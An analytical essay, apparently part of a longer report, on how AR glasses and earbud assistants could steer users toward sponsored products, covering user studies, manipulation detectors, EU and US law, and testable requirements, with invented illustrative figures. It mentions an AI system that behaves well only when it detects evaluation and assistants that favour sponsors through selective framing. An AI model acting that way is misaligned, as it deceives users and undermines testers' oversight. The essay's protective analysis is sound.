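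When the assistant opposed a participant's own view, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, but only about 20% thought it had inspired or changed their argument. When it shared their view, 10% noticed the imbalance and 34% reported an influence. The group that noticed the slant more often was therefore less likely to report being affected by it. They may have been partly right, since they also accepted fewer suggestions. But a tester who asked only about bias and one who asked only about influence would have disagreed about which group was more aware. The experiment with cameras and dog leashes found that people also underrate their reliance on AI shopping summaries.

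### Seeing an overlay and misjudging its purpose

Few experiments have manipulated what people see through a headset and then asked them to explain it. *Toward Safer Augmented Reality* (Cheng, 2025) describes one that a University of Washington team first published in 2023. Twenty-one people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them the real room through a camera. They believed the study was about how wearing a headset affects performance.

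In the first task, participants watched a red box on a real computer monitor and had to click as soon as it turned green. When the headset displayed a virtual green box while the real one was still red, 15 of 21 participants clicked too early. Nobody had clicked early in the previous round, when they wore the headset but saw nothing virtual. Six people also clicked early when the virtual box was red, which suggests that surprise caused some of the errors. The virtual boxes also seem to have slowed people down in the same round's trials without one, where 39% of clicks were unusually slow, compared with 6% in the previous round. However, the 39% includes each person's first trial, before any virtual box had appeared.

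In the second task, participants memorised sequences of flashing buttons while the headset played distracting sounds. Twelve people failed at the fourth level, compared with two in the round without sounds. The sounds had much less effect at the easier second level.

The third task resembled a highlight that draws attention away from something important. Participants counted virtual playing cards while the real monitor displayed an instruction to raise their hand immediately. The instruction became larger and eventually flashed, but 13 of the 21 responded only after the cards had gone. The researchers had told 16 participants to stay aware of their surroundings, and 6 of them responded while the cards were still there, as did 2 of the 5 who had not been told this. These groups are too small to show whether the advice helped. There was no round without cards, so nobody knows how many people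 would have missed the instruction without them.

The researchers interviewed the participants before revealing the study's purpose, and 20 of the interviews survived. Fourteen people at first took the virtual boxes and sounds for glitches. Others thought they were meant to help. One wondered whether the beeps were a hint, and another thought the coloured boxes were there to improve performance. Seven initially mistook the sounds for real ones, such as a phone ringing in the room. Ten guessed that the strange events might be a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out its full purpose, but the attacks still affected all of them.

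Most participants could answer the first of the four questions, because they knew that the boxes were virtual, but few knew whose interest the boxes served. Glitches are so common in this kind of software that users can mistake manipulation for a glitch. A user whose glasses keep outlining the wrong coffee may likewise conclude that the software is bad at reading prices. The results for sounds matter to anyone testing earbuds, because a user who mistakes an added sound for a real one gets even the first question wrong.

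Some participants learned to ignore the virtual boxes, but this could lead to mistakes. One decided that the virtual box matched the real one, then clicked at the wrong moment when the pattern changed.

The size of the study's effect doesn't carry over to shopping, because its participants were mostly young people with technical backgrounds who had to react within a fraction of a second, whereas someone buying coffee can stop and think. The comparison round had no virtual content, so the study can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of any unexpected overlay. In a demonstration closer to everyday use, researchers at Duke University had people drive a toy car through a miniature city while viewing it through a headset. The headset relabelled a hospital as a hotel and added a false stop sign. In one trial, two of three people went off course without noticing, according to heise's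 *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*. This shows that such errors happen, but three people are too few to estimate how often.

### When a warning reduces influence

The team behind the 2023 writing experiment later tested whether warnings would help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people in total. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them beforehand that the suggestions would be biased, and told others immediately afterwards that they had been. Neither message reduced the suggestions' effect on people's opinions.

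A warning might still have helped a little. With four equal groups of about 270, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 SD. A warning that removed a quarter of a typical effect would probably go undetected, although the researchers' earlier measurements of people's opinions would make it easier to detect.

Writing also differs from reading a label. In the first experiment, suggestions that appeared as people typed had more influence than a list of the same arguments shown before they began. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, an explanation that wouldn't apply to someone looking at a coffee label. However, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

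Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that warnings can work. They asked students to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, with the rule reversed for half of the students. An AI system advised them on 60 samples but consistently misclassified one kind, and the students then judged 25 more alone.

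In the first experiment, 64 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 read that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read about the errors followed bad advice less than those who read about the accuracy, and repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes once it was gone. This supports labelling a doubtful verdict "often wrong" instead of "usually right", though Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people equally cautious. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in the second experiment, but in the third, students who had the AI's advice and a warning still made more errors than students who worked without the AI.

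The two sets of results may differ because of what people could do with the warning. The students could look at the sample and see which colour was more common. People writing about the death penalty had no such check, and they couldn't tell from "these suggestions are biased" which of their own thoughts to correct. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookselling experiment had the same weakness. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in task, outcome and participants, and none varied how easily people could check the AI.

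Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied a kind of influence that is even harder to check. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation, so each person had one conversation with sensing and one without it before the disclosure, and one of each afterward.

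| | Without body data | With body data |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Conversations that moved opinion towards the chatbot, before and after disclosure | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 |

Before disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with the data than without it. After disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points and not significant. But people's opinions moved about as much in the second half of the session as in the first. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Disclosure may therefore have changed what people thought of the chatbot without protecting their opinions.

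That conclusion is tentative. Disclosure always came at the halfway point, so tiredness or practice could have caused the drop in ratings, and 24 people are too few to show that the chatbot's influence survived disclosure. It is also unclear whether the body data had any effect, because the chatbot was instructed to adapt its tone only when it had the data. It then asked fewer questions, and 68% of its replies contained question marks, compared with 92% otherwise. A fairer comparison would give both versions the instruction but give one of them another person's heart rate. Testers of earbuds or glasses that read the wearer's pulse should run that comparison before attributing any effect to the sensing.

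None of these experiments tested a nudge that came with its own disclosure, such as an outline labeled "This outline is meant to make you look here, and the maker paid for it." Williams-Ceci suggested that people may need a warning alongside the biased suggestion. Glasses can provide one because their annotations appear as the user is choosing. Over earbuds, a spoken warning would delay every recommendation by a few seconds, and users might stop listening to it.

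A tester can find out whether a disclosure protects users or only informs them by measuring both in the same randomised experiment. The following invented results are for groups of 1,000 users who each asked for the cheapest coffee, which costs $7.50. The sponsored packet costs $9.

| What users saw | Chose the sponsored coffee | Knew that a sponsor had paid |
|---|---|---|
| No outline | 24% | – |
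| Sponsor's outline | 31% | 12% |
| Outline with "Paid placement" | 29% | 78% |
| Outline with "Paid placement. The cheapest packet is $7.50" | 25% | 80% |

The short label informed most users, but the 2-point fall in sponsored choices is within the margin of error of about 4 points. The longer message reduced sponsored choices by 6 points. This could be because it gave users something to check or because it pointed them to another packet. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester should add a group that sees the price without the disclosure.

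A disclosure that informs users without reducing the outline's influence is still useful. Users can switch off paid outlines, complain or buy different glasses, and by Susser and colleagues' account the influence is no longer hidden. But an operator can't cite the 78% as evidence that the outline has stopped steering people. The tester should also check that disclosures don't make users ignore accurate annotations, since someone who learns to distrust every outline may overlook a correct allergy warning.

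### Software that monitors the augmented view

If users can't reliably detect manipulation, software might do it for them. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, built a detector called VIM-Sense. It compares the camera's view of a scene with and without the headset's overlays. One part reads any text in both views, and a vision-language model checks whether the overlay has changed the scene's meaning. In one example, a virtual mark turns the "3" on a motorway exit sign into an "8".

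VIM-Sense was right 88.94% of the time on its creators' own collection of 452 pairs of videos from 202 scenes. It took an average of 7.07 seconds in a simulation and 7.17 seconds in an Android app. In that time, a driver at 100 kilometres an hour would travel almost 200 metres, and a shopper might already have put the coffee in the basket. Newer models may be faster, but false alarms could remain a problem. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of honest overlays would raise about 22 false alarms a day for a user who saw 200 of them.

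For a paid but truthful outline, a better model would not be enough, because the outline falls outside the definition of an attack. Xiu and Gorlatova treat a scene as a set of meaningful pieces of information. Call the set in the real view R and the set in the augmented view A. They define three kinds of attack:

- Replacement: a piece of information in R has a different meaning in A.
- Obfuscation: A contains only part of R, because an overlay hides the rest.
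- Extra wrong information: A contains everything in R plus something that contradicts R.

Suppose the glasses add the label "second cheapest of the five" to the sponsored coffee. The label replaces and hides nothing, and it follows from the price tags, so it doesn't contradict the scene. The label omits the weight, which would change the user's mind but is still printed on the packet. A perfect detector would pass the label, and would pass a plain outline for the same reason.

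*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower definition. Its benchmark, ContrAR, contains 312 headset videos of navigation, safety inspection, shopping and a smart apartment. In half of them, two virtual elements contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text that says the restroom is on the right. Ten people checked the classifications. The eleven models tested understood the contradictions reasonably well but had room for improvement, and combining accuracy with speed was hard.

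A single false label would pass this test if no other virtual element contradicted it. If the glasses called the $9 coffee "cheapest of the five", VIM-Sense could in principle catch the error by reading the price tags, but a detector that followed ContrAR's definition would not be designed to detect it. The benchmark is designed for cases where a malicious app interferes with an honest one, and it assumes the headset's operating system is trustworthy. With an annotating assistant, one company may control the glasses, annotations and advertising, and its labels will usually be consistent with one another.

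To detect selective annotation, a monitor would need information that is in neither view, including the user's request, the facts the assistant had and the list of sponsors. It would also have to compare many cases, as a tester does with paired scenes. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest product 200 times, and a sponsor's product is the cheapest 40 times but is outlined 90 times. The difference would show that the assistant often ignored the request in a sponsor's favour. Software on the user's phone could keep this count if the operator published its sponsors, though no one appears to have tested such a monitor.

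A simpler protection is a "reality button", which heise describes as a control that hides every overlay at once. Cheng recommends something similar. Pressing the button would let users answer the first of the four questions reliably, because whatever disappears came from the glasses. It wouldn't show them who paid, or erase the impression that an outline has already made.

### Training users to resist

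*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching people how AI works makes them harder to persuade. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and then chose the responses that would earn a higher reward. Some examples showed how models learn to use emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

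The 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped them choose among five hotels while promoting some as "Featured". The hotel task is the closest to what an annotating assistant does, because the influence came mainly from how the chatbot presented the options.

Across all three tasks, the tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be very small. The tasks involved no real money, and nobody tested whether the resistance lasted beyond the session. The tutorial also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted, so an operator can't use such a questionnaire to show that its users are safe.

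The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant in general, since fewer gave to the charity as well. On the coffee shelf, if 31% of users choose the sponsored coffee when it has an outline, the same 42% drop in odds would reduce that to about 21%, below the 24% who choose it with no outline. Some users would then be avoiding a coffee they would otherwise have bought. The experiment had no group that chose a hotel without any promotion, so it can't show whether the tutorial removed the chatbot's influence or made people avoid the featured hotels.

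Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did (6.17 versus 5.31 on a seven-point scale), and as more persuasive. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of discernment because they consider the hotel recommendations ethical. But the chatbot was promoting particular hotels, so the training could equally have made people trust a system that was steering them. To tell the difference, a tester would have to show trained and untrained users a mixture of paid outlines and outlines that follow their request. Good training would reduce the influence of the paid outlines without reducing the benefit of the requested ones.

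Testing warnings and lessons on simulated users first is cheaper, but the results may not match how people respond. In OpenAI's version of the test where a chatbot asks for money, another AI played the target, and the chatbot succeeded up to 57% of the time. In the experiment with people, only 32.4% of the untrained participants agreed to pay.

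## Setting requirements and pass marks

A test can show that an outline raised sponsored purchases by 3 percentage points, but someone still has to decide whether that is too much. The law prohibits some kinds of influence, and AI developers have their own rules, but none of these sets a percentage limit. Anyone who builds or judges an annotating assistant has to translate terms such as "materially distort" into something a tester can measure.

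### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale, supply or use of AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how authorities should apply the ban. It applies only if the system uses a prohibited technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly.

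The prohibited techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include images and sounds too brief or faint for people to notice. The guidelines also list "misdirection", drawing attention to one thing to keep a person from noticing another. Misdirection could include an outline that keeps a user from seeing a half-price sign, although "subliminal" doesn't fit well because the user can see the outline.

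Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to undermine a person's free choice, often by exploiting biases. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from users' ratings, unless the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. One of the Commission's examples is a system that behaves well when it recognises that someone is evaluating it, then goes back to its usual behaviour. An assistant that favoured sponsors except during paired-scene tests would fit this description.

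To count as material distortion, a technique must substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. To be informed, the person needs to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, but they can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. The idea of an average person comes from EU consumer law, where it is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. A measured effect of 7 points would therefore be useful evidence of how people typically react, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether there was material distortion.

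Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm accumulates. But the effect on each individual must be significant.

The sponsored coffee would almost certainly escape the ban for this reason. Suppose the glasses hide the sponsor's payment and a user buys the $9 packet instead of the $7.50 one. The technique may well qualify, but the user has lost only $1.50. That isn't a significant loss for any one user, even if a million others lose the same amount. The answer could change if the coffee contained hazelnut, the user had told the glasses about a nut allergy, and the outline drew attention away from the allergen warning.

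The meeting summary that left out the coffee contract's three-year term is a stronger case. In the invented results, people who heard it were more likely to sign, and very few of them knew about the term. Leaving out the term could make the summary misleading, and people who don't know how long a contract lasts can hardly make an informed decision. The harm depends on the contract. If the office drank 40 cups a day and paid 30 cents more per cup than before, it would lose $9,000 over three years, at 250 working days a year. That might be significant for a small firm but not for a large one, and an authority would also have to decide whether a company's loss counts as harm to a person or group.

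The ban also covers harm to people other than the user. If glasses wrongly labelled a job applicant's statements as lies and the applicant was turned down as a result, the harm could count even though the applicant never wore the glasses.

### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

EU consumer law is a more likely obstacle to the coffee outline because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices by businesses. A practice can break the law if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, even if nobody proves that it did. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so "Second cheapest of the five" could be unlawful even though it is true. In a 2024 case,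 Compass Banca, the same court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. This makes it harder for an operator to argue that a sensible shopper would have checked the weight.

Since 2022, the directive has also banned search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. A court would have to decide whether asking smart glasses "Which should I get?" in front of a shelf counts as an online search.

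The directive protects consumers, so it doesn't cover an office that buys coffee from a supplier. The office's larger loss might still fall under the AI Act's ban, whereas the shopper's small loss may fall under consumer law but not the ban.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. An undisclosed payment for a recommendation would usually qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Unlike the European ban, the policy treats a small harm to many people as potentially substantial, so a million losses of $1.50 could count. The FTC has also brought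 cases on behalf of small businesses, so the office might have some protection.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

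Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to any business with an online interface, while a similar rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The software in a pair of glasses would probably count as an online interface if the final text keeps the broad definition in existing EU law.

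The proposal also lists ten manipulative designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, one of them gives consumers the impression that the highlighted option is their only choice. Outlining one of five visible packets of coffee wouldn't normally give that impression, but a voice in the user's ear that names only one coffee comes closer, especially if the user has poor eyesight.

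Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for its user, deals with conflicts of interest more directly. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that on first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. Under any of these settings, if the software received payment for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation. Glasses set to reorder coffee without asking would still have to ask each time a sponsor had paid.

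Glasses that only outline a packet, which the user then takes to the till, can't conclude a contract and so would fall outside Article 26. An operator might therefore leave out the "buy" function and keep the paid outlines. The proposal bans conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules, but it is unclear whether leaving out a function would count.

The rules on targeting also have a gap. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 is much narrower, covering only minors and advertising based on sensitive data such as health. An operator that showed more sponsored outlines to tired users would risk breaching the general ban on manipulation, but probably not Article 12.

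Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that has lobbied for stronger rules. Experiments on disclosure partly support this criticism, since they show that people can learn a sponsor has paid for a recommendation and still be almost as likely to follow it. Article 26 would add a pause for confirmation, which might help, but none of those experiments tested one.

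In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to add new designs to the list of banned practices, but object that it covers only the digital part of the list. This could matter for glasses, which combine a physical shelf with a digital label. A new form of manipulation might depend on both, for instance if a shop arranged its shelves to suit the outlines.

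### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models not to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Both documents therefore cover selection and omission, at least in principle.

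Relying on these rules presents two difficulties. First, an operator's sponsor has an agenda that isn't the model's own, and an operator can legitimately ask a model to promote its products, so the model may have to determine when promotion becomes deception. Second, the rules govern only the model. If separate ranking software chooses which packet to outline and the model just writes the label, the model may never receive any information about the other four coffees.

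The developers' rules also don't show how models behave. In the experiment with sponsored flights, models from both companies sometimes recommended the more expensive sponsored flight. A builder can use a developer's rules to choose what to test, but not as evidence that an assistant would pass.

### Proposals for augmented reality

Rosenberg proposes that sponsored virtual objects look different from real ones, for example by glowing or shimmering. Simulated salespeople would have to look distinct from real people, announce when they were promoting something and name the sponsor. Rosenberg would also prohibit simulated characters from borrowing features of the user's face, a tactic that can increase trust.

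Making sponsored content distinct would help users who might otherwise mistake a paid object for a real one. But experiments on visual attention suggest that a glow would draw the eye to a sponsored product on a shelf, so a rule meant to protect users could increase the sponsor's sales. A dull, standard mark would be safer, and a tester should check that it doesn't attract more attention than an unpaid label. For earbuds, the equivalent might be a separate voice that reads only paid messages.

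O'Hagan and colleagues argue for new human rights over what people perceive. "Perceptual autonomy" would give people control over who can alter their view of the world, and "perceptual agency" concerns which parts of the world anyone may alter. The two rights could conflict, since a user's right to see labels on passers-by might interfere with those people's control over how they appear. A soft-drink company could pay to hide a rival's advertisements from people wearing augmented-reality glasses. O'Hagan and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that existing rights may be enough if courts interpret them for the new technology.

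Consent would not resolve every case. In one of the essay's examples, a shopper agrees to let glasses point out deals on vinyl records, but the glasses show only one company's deals. The shopper has consented to guidance without knowing its purpose.

O'Hagan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an early draft of the AI Act failed to account for augmented reality's ability to manipulate people openly, and even with their consent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that later changes broadened the ban, and the Commission's guidelines now include techniques that people notice but can't resist. The criticism still applies to small harms such as the coffee purchase.

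Rights of this kind are too general for a tester to check directly. But to control who alters their view, a person must at least be able to turn the alterations off, find out who paid for them and see what each one replaced.

### Requirements a tester can check

The table turns these ideas into five requirements. The pass marks are illustrations, not published standards.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
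|---|---|---|
| The user's criteria determine what the assistant marks | Give it 1,000 scenes, each with a request and a known best match | It marks the best match in at least 950, and its errors don't favour sponsors |
| Sponsorship has no effect | Run paired scenes, then compare the choices of randomly assigned users | The effect is under 1 point on highlights and under 3 points on choices |
| The user can reach the original | Ask users to find the source of an annotation | 95% find it within 10 seconds |
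| The assistant records what it showed | Compare the record with a separate film of the display | All of 300 random moments match |
| The user can easily turn annotations off | Ask people who have never used the assistant to do it | 95% succeed within 3 seconds, and the annotations stay off |

Each requirement places a burden on the user or the operator. The assistant has to know the user's criteria to follow them, and a user who asks "Which should I get?" hasn't given any. The assistant could ask, but a five-second question ten times a day would take about five hours a year. Saved preferences would avoid most of these questions, but they could go out of date. The operator also needs reliable facts about every product, including facts that would count against a sponsor.

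The surest way to prevent sponsorship from having an effect is to keep the list of sponsors away from the software that selects and words annotations. The operator could still sell advertising on a separate screen that users open when they want to see offers, but it would give up the income from steering. If sponsors paid $1 for each extra sale and the assistant produced 30 extra sales per user each year, the operator would lose $30 a year per user and might charge more for the glasses. Testing the output is relatively cheap. If random variation made 10% of paired scenes differ, a test of about 8,600 pairs would have an 80% chance of showing that an unbiased assistant's bias was under 1 percentage point. Testing users' choices is more expensive because it requires participants. At $5 each, 10,000 participants would cost $50,000, and the operator would have to repeat the test after major updates.

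At a shelf, the user can easily check the original because the packet is still there. A meeting summary needs a recording, with a link from each sentence to the moment it describes. An hour of compressed speech takes up only about 11 megabytes, but recording affects the privacy of everyone in the room, and some places require all of them to agree to it. For live translation, the earbuds could keep just the last 30 seconds so that the user can replay a doubtful phrase or share it with someone who speaks the language. Access to the original won't undo all the influence of a slanted annotation, as the experiment on search summaries showed.

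A record of annotations must include the user's request, the facts the assistant had, what it showed, the sponsors at the time and the software version. An auditor can't detect omissions without knowing which facts the assistant held back. If the record is correct for all 300 sampled moments, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. However, the record reveals where the user went and what they looked at. Rosenberg wants companies to stop keeping behavioural data, which conflicts with this requirement. One compromise is to store the record on the user's phone, leave out gaze and pulse data, delete entries after 90 days, and let auditors see only what users choose to share. Auditors would then have less evidence, and the users who agreed to share might not be typical.

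If an off switch removes every annotation, someone who uses it to escape advertising may also lose an allergy warning, and a deaf user may lose the captions they need to follow a conversation. Separate switches for promotions, recommendations and captions would help, although users would take longer to find the right one. Some users will never use any of the switches, so an assistant that offers them still has to meet the other requirements.

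### Showing that an effect is small enough

An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for the second requirement, because an operator would pass unless the data contradicted the assumption that sponsorship has no effect. An operator could therefore pass by testing so few people that even a large effect would look like chance.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the operator. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as a limit fixed in advance, here 3 percentage points in either direction, unless the data rule this out. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect, and the assistant passes only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 percentage points. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each end, and each has a 5% risk of error.

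Suppose the tester randomly assigns users to an assistant with sponsorship switched on or off. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the sponsored coffee and each group has n people, the interval extends on either side of the difference by:

1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The following results are invented.

| Sponsorship on | Sponsorship off | People in each group | Difference | 90% interval | Result |
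|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 20% | 1,000 | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 | Fail |
| 20.5% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.5 points | −2.5 to 3.5 | Fail |
| 20.5% | 20% | 5,000 | 0.5 points | −0.8 to 1.8 | Pass |

With a difference of 6 points, the assistant clearly fails, since the data are consistent with an effect of up to 9 points. The two smaller differences are identical, but with 1,000 people in each group the tester can't rule out an effect of 3.5 points. An ordinary test would show "no significant difference" for that result, and the operator might advertise it as proof of neutrality. The equivalence test instead gives the operator a reason to recruit more people.

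A test would need about 3,050 people in each group to give an assistant with no sponsor effect an 80% chance of passing. An assistant with a true effect of 3 points would have no more than about a 5% chance, however many people took part. The result depends more on chance when the true effect is between 0 and 3 points. For example, with 5,000 people in each group, an assistant with a true effect of 1.5 points would pass about 58% of the time.

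An operator that passes can claim only that the effect of sponsorship is below the limit, not that there is no effect. If 21% chose the sponsored coffee with sponsorship on and 20% with it off, and each group had 50,000 people, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The assistant would pass, but the result would also be strong evidence that sponsorship had an effect.

Operators could also exploit the 5% risk of error. If an operator tested 20 versions, each with a true effect of 3 points, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. To prevent this, the operator should register each test before it starts and publish every result.

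As with paired scenes, an average can hide a large effect on a few users. A 25-point effect on 2% of users would add only 0.5 points to the average. The tester should therefore set a separate limit for groups the assistant might target, and recruit enough people from each to test it.

### Who should set the limit

A limit of 3 points is about as large as the effect that laboratory studies suggest an outline would have on coffee purchases, so many paid outlines could pass. This is another reason to set a tighter limit for paired scenes, which can detect a bias in what the assistant highlights before that bias has any measurable effect on sales.

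Suppose a million users each choose a coffee once a week, and each choice that sponsorship changes costs the user $1.50.

| Effect of sponsorship | Choices changed in a year | Total cost to users | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 260,000 | $390,000 | $0.39 |
| 3 points | 1,560,000 | $2,340,000 | $2.34 |

Few users would notice a loss of $2.34 a year, and hardly any would complain. But rival coffee makers would lose more than 1.5 million sales, and the sponsor would have good reason to keep paying. The same assistant would also annotate many other products, so separate sponsors could each stay under the limit and still have a substantial combined effect on a user's spending. There should therefore be a limit for the assistant as a whole as well as for each product.

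The operator knows the technology best, but it shouldn't set the limit on steering alone, because it earns more from a looser one. Users could say how much steering they would accept in return for cheaper glasses, though they can't speak for rival sellers or for people the glasses label. Courts are unlikely to provide a number, since the average-consumer test isn't statistical. The most defensible arrangement would be for a regulator or independent standards body to set a maximum after hearing from users, sellers and operators, and for an outside laboratory to run the tests. Operators could then compete by promising lower limits. This arrangement would be slower than letting companies set their own limits, and a standard based on today's glasses might soon be out of date.

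The limit should also depend on what is at stake. Three points might be tolerable for coffee but not for loans, medicines or votes, because a mistake can do much more harm and an election can be decided by less than one point. Even if a political label had no effect, showing that it changes fewer than 1 in 100 choices would require about 43,000 people in each group if opinion were evenly divided. Few operators could afford that for every label. For choices like these, it would be more practical to ban paid influence, since an inspector can check, without recruiting any participants, whether the selection software has access to a list of sponsors.
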